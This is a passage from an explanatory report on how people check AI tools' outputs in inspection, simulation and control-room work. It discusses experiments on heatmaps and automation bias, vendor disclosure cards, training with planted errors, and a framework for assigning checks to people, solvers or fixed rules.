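Senoner and colleagues ran the factory experiment in June and July 2021. All 56 people available on one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of the 48 to see only the quality score and the other 26 to see a heatmap as well.

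Across 9,600 assessments, workers judged boards more accurately with heatmaps. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. It was 88.6% for workers with only the score and 96.3% for those with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points for the difference. The software alone reached 95.6%. With or without heatmaps, workers took about five seconds per board.

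Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the software's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only the score. The software made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, so this difference saved each worker about half an error. Workers with only the score overruled 6.5% of the 195 correct predictions, while workers with heatmaps overruled 1.4%, a difference of about ten errors per worker. Roughly 95% of the improvement therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions.

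The averages in the paper imply the following numbers of errors per 200 boards.

| | Defective boards approved | Good boards rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with score only | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Software alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Workers with heatmaps made about half as many errors as the software alone, but they approved just as many defective boards. They overruled nearly all of the software's wrong predictions, so at least 1.8 of the 2.0 defective boards they approved on average must have been ones it had correctly flagged. If the factory had scrapped every flagged board and asked people to check only the others, fewer defective boards would probably have got through, but the factory would have lost three good boards.

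A heatmap may help people find a defect the software missed when it shows information the score leaves out. If the score is roughly an average over the whole board, a missing component that covers 0.5% of the picture barely changes the score, but the gap can still show up as a red patch. Senoner and colleagues stress that both groups received identical predictions. The scores were identical, but only the group with heatmaps could see where the software had found a difference.

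The result for wrong predictions is less certain than it might seem from the number of assessments, because the workers all saw the same five mistakes and the statistical test accounts for differences between workers but not between mistakes. Five other mistakes might have been much harder to spot. The software used an image-similarity measure from 2004, and newer detectors may fail in other ways. Defects were also more common than in normal production, which could have made the workers more alert.

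### What radiologists did with heatmaps

In the X-ray experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each judged 50 chest X-rays online in early 2024. Seven of the X-rays showed lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for the 61 radiologists who saw only a score and 83.8% for the 52 who also saw a heatmap. The software alone scored 82.2%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the software's wrong predictions, while those with only a score overruled 57.7%.

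| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

In the factory, people with heatmaps followed the software more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Radiologists with heatmaps followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. They still made fewer errors overall, because the software was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. On average, a radiologist with heatmaps made about 4.4 fewer errors on those 45 and about 0.3 more on the other five.

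The lower overruling rate may be due to chance, since it comes from only five X-rays and the paper gives no significance test for it. Still, the evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI tool's mistakes comes from the factory, not the clinic. The heatmaps didn't help radiologists find more lesions, either. Both groups found 90.4% of them, compared with the software's 71.4%, but radiologists with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms.

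### Highlights in the wrong place

In two experiments by Müller and colleagues, participants looked at pictures of chocolate moulds and decided whether any of the bars was faulty. The screen always showed whether a simulated AI system had classified the mould as faulty. In half of each experiment, it also showed a box around the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand, which gave them control over the position that is hard to get with a real AI system. They sometimes put a box on intact chocolate when the real fault was somewhere else.

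The boxes sped up participants' decisions. They reduced errors when they marked the real fault, but increased errors when they marked the wrong place on a mould the system had correctly classified as faulty. Eye tracking showed that participants with boxes spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. Participants differed a lot in how they divided their attention.

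Even a careful person can be misled in this way. She checks the marked place, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the flag was a false alarm. In the inspection example, the software flags 93 defective brackets and 198 good ones. Suppose the highlight is in the wrong place on 10% of the defective ones and the inspector looks only where it points. She will find nothing wrong on about 207 brackets and release them all. She will be right about 198 of them, or more than 95%, but she will also release about nine defective brackets, more than the seven that the camera missed.

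Müller and colleagues review earlier research on visual cues that found similar effects. In mammography, marks on healthy tissue led readers to miss cancer in patients who had it. When marks on medical images had complete outlines instead of broken ones, readers found more of the tumours inside the marks but fewer of those outside. Another mammography study found that cues helped weaker readers but made the strongest ones worse, much as AI suggestions made high-performing teams worse in the bridge-design experiment.

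Misplaced highlights caused errors even on chocolate moulds, where the bars form a regular grid and any irregularity is a fault, so people do not have to distinguish faults from harmless features that look like them. There is little reason to expect misplaced highlights to cause fewer errors on welds, which have uneven surfaces.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the highlights is probably the most important difference. Circuit boards of one type look nearly identical, so a point-by-point comparison with good boards should usually put the red patch on the defect. When a highlight misses the defect, as in some of the chocolate trials, it hinders users instead of helping them.

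A heatmap's usefulness also depends on whether the user can check it by looking. A Siemens worker could compare the red patch with a picture of a faultless board and see that a component was missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, and the highlight may influence her. Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. A good reference picture may partly make up for a lack of experience.

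People's initial trust in the software probably mattered too. Siemens workers who had only the score did worse than the software alone because they overruled it too often, so they could improve a lot by following it more. A team that already accepts nearly all of its software's output has little to gain this way, but misplaced highlights can still mislead it. Senoner and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study of hospital diagnosis by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants also saw explanations from deliberately biased models, which may have reduced their trust in the accurate ones.

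These conditions fit the results, but a proper test would vary them within one experiment and include many more than five AI errors. Truss and colleagues (2026) list the Siemens study among the few that have tested explanations with experts doing real tasks. They also cite a meta-analysis that found that explanations improved performance overall, although the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the type of explanation and the user's expertise. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

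Many inspection decisions also lack a clear right answer, such as whether a scratch is bad enough to scrap a part. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller describes an experiment on whether highlights shift people's standards for such decisions. Participants saw chocolate bars that were all faulty, rated how serious each fault was and decided whether to keep or discard each bar. If highlights do shift standards, a factory could start scrapping more parts after adding heatmaps, even though neither the parts nor the written criteria had changed.

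### Written explanations and cited sources

Aharari notes that operators often struggle to interpret the outputs of inspection software, and language models can now describe a heatmap in words. Truss and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of the pictures in seven scenarios covering images, text and tables of data, then showed 128 people the pictures with and without the explanations. With the explanations, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Those with the least experience of such pictures gained the most.

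The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the software. The study did not test whether they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and more trust in both would not help them do so. The language model worked from the picture and some background information, so it could fluently explain a highlight that was in the wrong place. Truss and colleagues also describe research in which incorrect explanations of correct advice taught people faulty reasoning that they kept using after they stopped working with the AI.

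An answer is easier to check when it cites its source. If an AI assistant answers a question about element size and links to a page of the manual, the engineer can open the page and find out in a minute or two whether it supports the answer and applies to her version of the software. The link alone doesn't prove either, and a language model can retrieve the right page and still misread it.

Some software has users compare its output with the source document. Autodesk's *AI Transparency Cards* describe a feature that extracts prices and terms from subcontractors' construction bids. The estimator checks every value against the original document and confirms it before the software saves anything. This works for a price because the estimator can find it in the bid. The stress in a new bracket has to be calculated, so there is no document to check it against. A link to the textbook formula would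 let the engineer check the method, but not the load that the assistant had entered.

### What Autodesk's cards disclose

Autodesk publishes a card for each AI feature in its products and compares the cards to nutrition labels. They all use the same fields.

| Field | What it shows | How it helps an engineer judge an output |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The product, the feature, its purpose, and whether it is a beta or an early preview | A pre-release feature may have limited functions and may change |
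| Training data | Broad types, such as geometry or text, and sources, such as customers or licensed collections | Little, because the types do not identify the parts or materials |
| Personal data | Whether the training data include any | Not at all |
| Classification and choice | "Standard" or "Advanced", and whether customers can turn the feature off | A company can disable a feature it does not trust |
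| Human oversight | "Yes" or "No" | Shows whether she can review the output before it takes effect |
| Known limitations | Any of four standard warnings | Gives general cautions |
| Built-in safeguards | Measures such as encryption and anonymisation | Not at all, because they protect data |
| Model provider | Autodesk, another company or both | Shows who might change the underlying model |
| Primary technique | For example, classification or text generation | Suggests what kinds of error to expect |

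The "Human oversight" field is "Yes" for outputs that users can review first and "No" for those that the software applies without a required review. A feature with an optional preview seems to fit both. The field also doesn't show how difficult the review is. An engineer can check a suggested dimension in seconds but may need an hour to check a set of toolpaths, yet both features could be marked "Yes". The life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues showed that people can complete every step of a check and still overlook the error.

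"Not for safety-critical use" is the most specific of the four warnings. It means nobody should rely on the feature or its outputs to fulfil a safety function. The engineer still has to decide whether this applies to her bracket. If the motor hangs above a walkway, the bracket keeps it from falling on someone, so its strength is a safety matter. It seems she can still accept suggested dimensions for the sketch if she establishes the strength in some other way, but the warning doesn't specify what would be sufficient.

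The other warnings are that some actions are irreversible, that results may vary with input quality, and that repeated uses may produce inconsistent results. An engineer who knows that a script's changes are irreversible can save a copy of the model first. The two warnings about results apply to almost any AI tool, so they do little to help her tell which of her sketches is risky.

Unlike nutrition labels, Autodesk's cards contain no amounts, and they have no field for error rates, test results or a range of validity. For a surrogate model of brackets, a useful entry might specify steel plates 4 to 8 mm thick and 40 to 80 mm long, and report that 95% of predictions on 200 test designs were within 5% of the solver's result. An engineer with an aluminium bracket or a plate 300 mm long would then know that nobody had shown the model to work for her design.

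Vendors have good reason to publish several error rates for an assistant, because it may do too many different jobs for one rate to make sense. GPT-5 did much worse on loads than on boundary conditions in the *VFEAgent* tests, and an engineer who knew this would check the loads first. A vendor's tests may also not match a customer's conditions, and the wide variation in Deng's results supports this. A factory would therefore still need to run its own test, but it could compare the result with the published figure.

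### More use is not better judgement

Autodesk reports that customers who had seen the first version of the cards were 3.3 times more likely to use its AI features and 6.2 times more likely to share data to improve them. In the announcement, Autodesk gives no starting level and doesn't explain how it measured use. The 3.3 figure could mean that use rose from 2% to 6.6% of customers, or from 30% to 99%.

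Even an accurate measure of use would not show whether customers had become better at judging the features. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 right and 100 wrong. The table compares two hypothetical cards, one that only makes users more trusting and one that also helps them recognise errors.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | All suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
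| No card | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Card that only raises trust | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Card that improves judgement | 810 | 30 | 840 |

The card that only raises trust gets more use than the other card, but it also leads users to accept three times as many wrong suggestions. If a feature performed badly, an informative card should make people use it less. To measure appropriate reliance, Autodesk would have to record how often people follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as Senoner and colleagues did.

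Much of each card explains what happens to customers' data, which many customers want to know about. In Autodesk's survey of industry leaders, 60% named security as their biggest concern about adopting AI. Knowing how the company handles their drawings may give worried customers good reason to use a feature, but it doesn't help them judge whether the feature's next suggestion is right.

### What buyers can demand from vendors

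Whatever the law requires vendors to disclose, a buyer can ask for more in the contract. The guidance from CISA and its partners has a section on this. It warns that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. The agencies advise buyers to:

- negotiate contracts that require explicit details of the AI features and what they do;
- ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and find out where the models came from and where they run;
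- require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- set rules for how the vendor may use and store operating data, including for training;
- ask whether the product can run on site or without a constant connection to the vendor;
- specify when AI features can be turned on or off, and keep control of this.

The duty to disclose improper advice is probably the most valuable of these for judging outputs, because a single customer sees too few cases to notice a rare error. If an assistant sets a load wrongly in one of every 1,000 simulations, an engineer who runs 100 simulations a year has about a 10% chance of encountering the error each year. Across 5,000 such users, the error would occur about 500 times a year, and the vendor could learn of it if some of them noticed and reported it.

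The agencies also suggest asking for outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them, but they call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. A control-room operator with a few minutes to respond may not have time to read an explanation, let alone check it.

None of the six demands covers error rates. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies call it vital for operators to understand when an AI system can fail and how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and they suggest working with vendors to understand their product testing. A factory that copied only the list into its contract could learn where the inspection model runs and who supplied it, but not how many cracks it misses. The factory should also ask for the misses and false alarms at the threshold it plans to use, the number and kinds of parts in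 the vendor's test, and new test results whenever the vendor changes the model.

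## What training teaches users the limits, and how can it be tested?

Suppose the factory's tests show that the camera misses 7% of cracked brackets. The inspector still has to know what the missed cracks look like, and what to do if the camera starts to miss more. Several kinds of training can prepare her for this, and each helps with different mistakes.

General AI literacy, which EU law also addresses, covers how AI tools behave in general. An engineer learns, for example, that a language model can return two different scripts for the same request. Knowledge of one tool's range of validity is narrower. For example, she might learn that a surrogate model was trained only on steel plates 40 to 80 mm long. She can use engineering knowledge to estimate that 500 newtons acting 60 mm from the weld should produce a stress of about 180 megapascals. Practice without the tool helps her stay able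 to do the job herself.

| What the user has learned | A mistake it helps her catch | A mistake that can still get past her |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | An assistant's claim that its own tests prove the script right | A wrong load in one of two plausible scripts |
| The tool's range of validity | A surrogate's prediction for a 300 mm plate | A wrong prediction for a 60 mm plate |
| Engineering knowledge | A stress of 90 megapascals where the formula gives 180 | An error too small for a hand calculation to reveal |
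| Practice without the tool | A crack that the camera did not flag, if she inspects the bracket | A crack in a bracket she has no reason to inspect |

A company can probably teach AI literacy or a tool's range in a day or two. Engineering knowledge takes years to learn, and the bending formula is no use to someone who doesn't recognize that the bracket is a plate fixed at one end.

### Letting trainees meet failures

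Seeing a tool fail seems to affect users much more than a warning that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two in a study of 24 engineering students, later excluding one who did not follow the procedure. The students supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with a similar software aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault.

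On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout the training for half the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten faults.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and faced 14 more faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been given the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also monitored the system more closely while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

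When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the work as the others had from the training. In a real plant, learning this way would mean that a fault went undetected, which is a good reason to teach the lesson in training. The groups were very small, though. The 18% is 2 students out of 11, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

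Practice with missed alarms taught students to watch for missed alarms, but it didn't make them check the aid's diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the repair it recommended, with almost equal numbers in each group. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only 49% of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses, while those who caught the error had opened 89%.

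The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. A further experiment tested 45 people a week after three and a half hours of training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed one. The training also gave the groups different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

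Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover every function of a tool and the ways it can fail. Training should show inspectors a crack that the camera did not flag, a flag on a sound bracket, and a highlight on the wrong end of a cracked weld. It should show engineers a wrong load, a surrogate used outside its range, and a bolt problem that produced no warning. An engineer trained only on wrong loads may be no more likely than before to suspect a problem when no warning appears.

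Trainees also have to find out what they missed. The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter used these records to give feedback after every 20 minutes of training. Without that feedback, a trainee who overlooks an unflagged crack ends the exercise with more confidence in the camera.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the difference between 80% and 18% suggests that training still helps. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that an early wrong diagnosis made students less likely to follow a later one.

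### Courses about AI

Other studies test lessons about AI rather than practice with its failures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint it cites found that a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Both findings may well be right, because a student can learn to use a language model more thoughtfully and still not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

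*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with AI-trained doctors that compared error-free advice from a language model with advice that contained errors. The trial can measure how much bad advice harms their diagnostic reasoning, but not how much the training helped, because there was no untrained group.

None of these trials involved engineers or plant operators, so they do not show whether a literacy course would help an engineer notice a wrong load. The life-support experiments were closer to control-room work, but the participants were students and their aid did not use machine learning.

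### When an output looks wrong

CISA and its partners give more practical advice in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology. They want staff to learn the fundamentals of AI, check its outputs against other evidence and know what to do if an output is invalid. That evidence could come from vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or the human senses. If the maintenance software rates the bracket's motor as healthy, a technician who hears the bearing grinding has a reason to overrule it.

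The other evidence has to be independent of the software. Suppose the maintenance model uses a temperature sensor on the motor, and that sensor reads 20 degrees too low. A planner who checks the model's output against the same sensor will find that they agree and may miss the error.

The agencies also advise companies to write procedures for intervening and to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. For the inspection camera, a procedure should state who can stop the line, who will inspect by hand, and how many of the brackets already passed need rechecking. A supervisor can rehearse the procedure by switching the camera off during a shift. The rehearsal would also show whether the inspector has the authority to act, which training cannot give her.

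The agencies list the loss of manual skills as a risk and suggest that keeping people involved in decisions helps to maintain their training. That probably depends on the kind of involvement. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who had trouble returning to manual work were those whose aid had carried out the repairs. They had taken part in every decision by confirming the repair, but this gave them little practice in carrying out repairs themselves.

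### Evidence that skills erode

The guidance cites no study that measured a loss of skill. Oppermann and colleagues also name deskilling as a key challenge in industrial quality control, after two years of workshops, interviews and other work with manufacturers and technology providers. They worry that inspectors who depend on automation will gradually lose the ability to question decisions and diagnose problems. But theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure anyone's ability. It cites a 2023 case study of skill erosion at an accounting firm, which makes the worry more credible but doesn't show how quickly inspectors or engineers would lose their skills.

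Inspectors' skills could erode because the camera limits which cracks they see. An inspector working without a camera handles all 100 cracked brackets in a batch of 10,000. If a camera screens the batch first, she handles only the 93 it flagged, and she knows before she looks that something may be wrong. She gets plenty of practice with cracks the camera can detect but almost none with the seven it missed.

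A factory could measure changes in an inspector's ability to find cracks by having her inspect a batch with known cracks once a year, with the camera off. The batch would have to be large, because if she finds 90 of 100 cracks one year and 80 of 100 the next, the ten-point drop has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

To counter deskilling, Oppermann and colleagues propose building training that adapts to the user's level into inspection software, and keeping records of findings where people can access them, not only inside the AI. They have not yet tested these ideas in a factory.

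### People who learned on older software

Newcomers may have a different problem, since they never acquired the skill in the first place. Krystian Link, the software reseller whom Wong interviewed, believes that people who learned on simulation tools without AI know what to expect and so find it easier to catch AI errors. This is his opinion rather than a test result.

Experience with older, menu-based software plausibly helps users check an AI assistant's work. Someone who has picked loads and supports from menus for years knows which choices the assistant has to make, and therefore where to look for a bad one. But nearly everyone with ten years' experience learned on older software, so their advantage may come either from the software or from ten years of seeing which parts break.

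The answer affects how companies should train newcomers. If people learn the limits by setting up simulations by hand, a newcomer could simulate 20 brackets that way before she gets access to the assistant. If the knowledge comes from years of seeing parts fail, 20 exercises won't replace it, and an experienced colleague will have to review her work for much longer. Researchers could test this by giving the manual exercises to half of a group of newcomers, then checking how well everyone spots the errors in the same faulty simulations.

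Studies in other fields have directly compared experts with newcomers. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
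|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, experience helped a great deal, although even the most experienced group was right less than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on correct suggestions would not have known which of them could catch an error. The review cautions that the AI product was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real one.

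Subject knowledge gave less protection in an experiment on tutoring decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time. According to the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others, and people in general defer to the AI more when its output is harder to check.

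Experts can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Senior engineers may therefore need different exercises from newcomers, with more cases in which the tool is right and the engineer is wrong.

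### Planting known errors

A company can test whether its staff catch errors by planting some in their routine work. In simulation work, a senior engineer could copy finished jobs that an AI assistant had set up, move the load in one, change the material in another, and put the copies in the normal review queue. She would keep a private list of the changes, count how many the reviewer reports, and withdraw every copy before anyone can build from it.

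Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 66% to 90%. If her true rate were 66%, she would have about a 1 in 40 chance of catching 40 or more, and if it were 90%, she would have about the same chance of catching 40 or fewer. If she catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Even someone who catches all 20 errors in a short test could have a true rate of 83%.

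She may catch some kinds of error less often than her average. If half the 50 errors were wrong loads and half were wrong materials, she might have caught 24 of the 25 wrong loads but only 16 of the 25 wrong materials. The life-support experiments suggest such gaps are likely, since people learned to look for the particular failure they had encountered.

The total can also hide differences between people. Suppose five reviewers checked ten errors each, and four of them caught everything while the fifth caught nothing. The total is again 40 out of 50, but none of the five has a catch rate near 80%. The interval of 66% to 90% would also be misleading, because it is calculated as if every error had the same chance of being caught.

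A reviewer who rejects every job will catch all 50 errors, so the test also has to include sound jobs. The company can then count how many of those she rejects.

Planted errors can distort the result in several ways:

- **They make errors more common.** In the inspection example, about 1 in 1,390 of the brackets that the camera passed was defective. If the factory adds 50 cracked brackets to that batch, the figure becomes 1 in 171, and an inspector who keeps finding cracks will look harder. Adding one cracked bracket to every 10,000 would hardly change the working conditions, but it would take 500,000 brackets to complete the test.
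- **They may be too easy.** A person inventing an error tends to think of an obvious one, while the errors that get past a good tool are often subtle. Real mistakes that reached a customer, or that someone found late, make better material.
- **People may recognise them.** If the planted cracks all come from one old batch of steel, inspectors may learn to spot the steel.
- **People may resent them.** Staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting their managers. The company can announce that it plants errors without saying when, although the announcement will itself make people somewhat more careful.

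Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live work, such as a false reading shown to an operator running a real reactor, so control-room staff need a simulator.

The same method can test a course. The company randomly picks half of its reviewers to take the course first, then plants the same kinds of error in the work of both halves. It needs about 80 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% caught to 80%. It should repeat the test some months later to see whether the improvement lasts.

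### Completed courses and override rates

Companies more often record who has finished a course, which is easy but doesn't measure how many errors those people now catch. Many may not even do that. In Smart Industry's *Future of manufacturing still depends on human judgment*, an executive at Skillsoft, which sells training, writes that 16% of employees receive training before new AI tools arrive and that 11% of organisations use formal skills assessments. She gives no source for either figure.

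The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that people reject or change. It at least describes what people do, but it combines good overrides with bad ones. Suppose an assistant gives each of two engineers 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong.

| | Wrong suggestions overruled | Right suggestions overruled | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 40 | 10 | 5% | 80% |
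| Engineer B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 10% |

If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that a person overrules and d the share of right ones that she overrules, then

override rate = ec + (1 − e)d.

The company wants to know c and d but sees only the overall override rate, which also changes when the tool changes. If an update reduces the wrong suggestions from 50 to 10, Engineer A's override rate will fall from 5% to about 1.8% even though she checks as well as before. A manager who watches only the rate might conclude that she has become careless.

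A combined score can mislead in the same way even when researchers know the right answers. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance, which counted both following correct advice and overruling wrong advice, rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants received explanations and a more detailed breakdown of the advice. But they had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. They had only followed the advice more often, and following it every time would have scored 75%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues more generally that people who merely comply with an accurate system are not relying on it appropriately.

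A company can estimate how many overrides were right by checking a sample of them afterwards, for example by cutting open some of the welds that inspectors rejected against the camera's advice. It would still know nothing about the wrong outputs that people accepted, because those don't appear in the override records.

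## Which checks should a person make, and which should a solver or a fixed rule make?

If a test with planted errors shows that a reviewer catches only four out of five wrong loads, her company can train her further or have software do part of the checking. A program can measure the position of the motor hole on every bracket, a task that would tire a person, but it can't decide whether that position suits the motor.

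In an October 2026 preprint, Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, proposes a way to divide this work. The framework splits a project into small units, such as drawing the part or choosing the load. Each unit gets an acceptance check, the test or judgement an AI output must pass before anyone uses it.

### Six arrangements for a unit of work

The table applies Tan's six arrangements to the bracket.

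| Arrangement | Example | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test of something AI made | Software measures the plate and hole that an AI-written CAD program produced | The part meets the written rule |
| Statistically calibrated gate | Software accepts AI-written inspection summaries that score above a tested threshold | Errors among accepted summaries are probably below a stated rate |
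| Human judgement with AI advice | The engineer decides how to model the weld after reading the assistant's suggestions | An authorised person made the decision |
| Human judgement of something AI made | The engineer accepts, edits or rejects a drafted report | An authorised person accepted the draft |
| Conventional tool kept as it is | The solver calculates the stress | A proven tool ran within its range |
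| No AI | A technician loads a finished bracket until it bends | AI played no part |

To choose an arrangement, a company first asks whether a proven tool already does the job and AI would add nothing useful. If so, it keeps the tool. Otherwise, it asks whether AI can contribute and the rules allow it, and then whether AI's output may become the finished product or only serve as advice. If AI may make the product, the company looks for a deterministic test, then for a calibrated gate. If it has neither, a person has to judge the draft. The test must already exist, so a company that plans to write a geometry checker next year needs a person to judge the drawings until the checker exists.

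AI is most useful where work is hard to do but easy to check. Writing a CAD program might take an engineer an hour, while measuring the result takes seconds. AI is less useful for comparing a stress of 180 megapascals with a limit of 250, because checking the answer means making the same comparison again.

The arrangements can't be ranked on a single scale, as the last column of the table shows. Where a person decides, the framework guarantees only that someone with authority made the decision and left a record. Tan says this doesn't make the decision correct.

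### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a spar, the main beam inside a wing. The segment had four holes and three stiffeners. Of the 17 units of work, one had a deterministic test and six were still done with conventional tools. Tan judged AI drafts in four units and made the decisions in the other six with AI advice. No unit had a calibrated gate, because calibrating one requires a run of similar jobs and Tan had only one spar.

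Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds. Separate software ran it, reopened the resulting file and measured the part's outlines, holes, stiffeners and areas, with a tolerance of a thousandth of a millimetre on positions. The part passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the model would have had two more attempts, guided only by the list of failed requirements. If those had failed too, an engineer's own CAD program would have had to pass the same test, and the work would have stopped if it did not.

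Before the study, Tan tested the checking software on 15 deliberately flawed versions of a correct design, and it rejected all of them. One version had a hole 1 mm out of place, and another was 1,000 times too large. Another printed the correct overall dimensions but had a hole in the wrong position.

A conventional solver then calculated the stresses in the accepted shape. All of them were well below the limit for the aluminium, but the software referred the question of the spar's strength to Tan instead of passing it, because the stresses had not met a condition called mesh convergence.

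### Mesh convergence

A solver divides a part into elements, which together form the mesh. It uses a simple formula to approximate what happens inside each element, so its answer depends partly on the size of the elements. To find out how much, an engineer repeats the run with smaller elements. Suppose three runs on the bracket, each with a finer mesh, give 168, 177 and 179 megapascals. The changes are shrinking, so an even finer mesh would probably make little difference, and the result has converged.

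If the runs gave 180, 240 and 320 megapascals, the computed stress would still depend heavily on the mesh. This often happens at a perfectly sharp inside corner, where the equations give an infinite stress and each finer mesh gives a higher value. A real corner is slightly rounded and the metal can yield a little, so the part may be sound, but the solver's number doesn't show how much margin the part has.

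Before the run, Tan set a rule that a stress counted as converged if it changed by no more than 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 elements and a fine mesh of 47,046. The table gives the results in megapascals under the heaviest downward or upward load that Tan called positive, and expresses each change relative to the fine-mesh value.

| Part of the spar | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged? |
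|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, the upright plate | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Flanges, the top and bottom plates, away from the clamped end | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | No |
| Stiffeners | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | No |

The flange stress rose by 64 megapascals with one refinement, and the results didn't show where it would stop rising. An engineer in a hurry might well have passed it anyway, because the highest stress in the table was only about 53% of the 469 megapascals at which the flange aluminium starts to deform permanently. The buckling resistance did converge, with a safety factor of 4.8 against a required 1.5, and the same software passed it.

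The referral also exposed a gap in the rule. Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak where the spar is clamped and had excluded that area from the flange measurement, but the highest remaining stress was at the other end, at a corner where the load enters the spar. When Tan later looked at the flange away from both ends, the stress was 179.4 megapascals on the medium mesh and 179.7 on the fine one, so the flange problem was probably confined to the ends. The stiffener stress still changed by about 13% without the elements nearest the flanges.

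Tan did not change the rule or the verdict. Excluding the second corner too might have made the flange pass, but an engineer learns little about a part by adjusting the test until the part passes. A better rule would have to apply to a new run.

Convergence shows that the solver has solved its equations accurately, but the equations may describe the wrong problem. If a script spreads the motor's load along the plate, the stress in the bracket will converge to 90 megapascals instead of the correct 180.

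The study covers one case and has one author, who also approved the criteria and made all the human judgements. One accepted CAD program isn't enough to estimate how often Claude would succeed, and Tan ran the solver analyses only once. The case shows that an engineer can apply the framework, but without a comparison to ordinary review, it can't show which catches more errors.

### What a passed check proves

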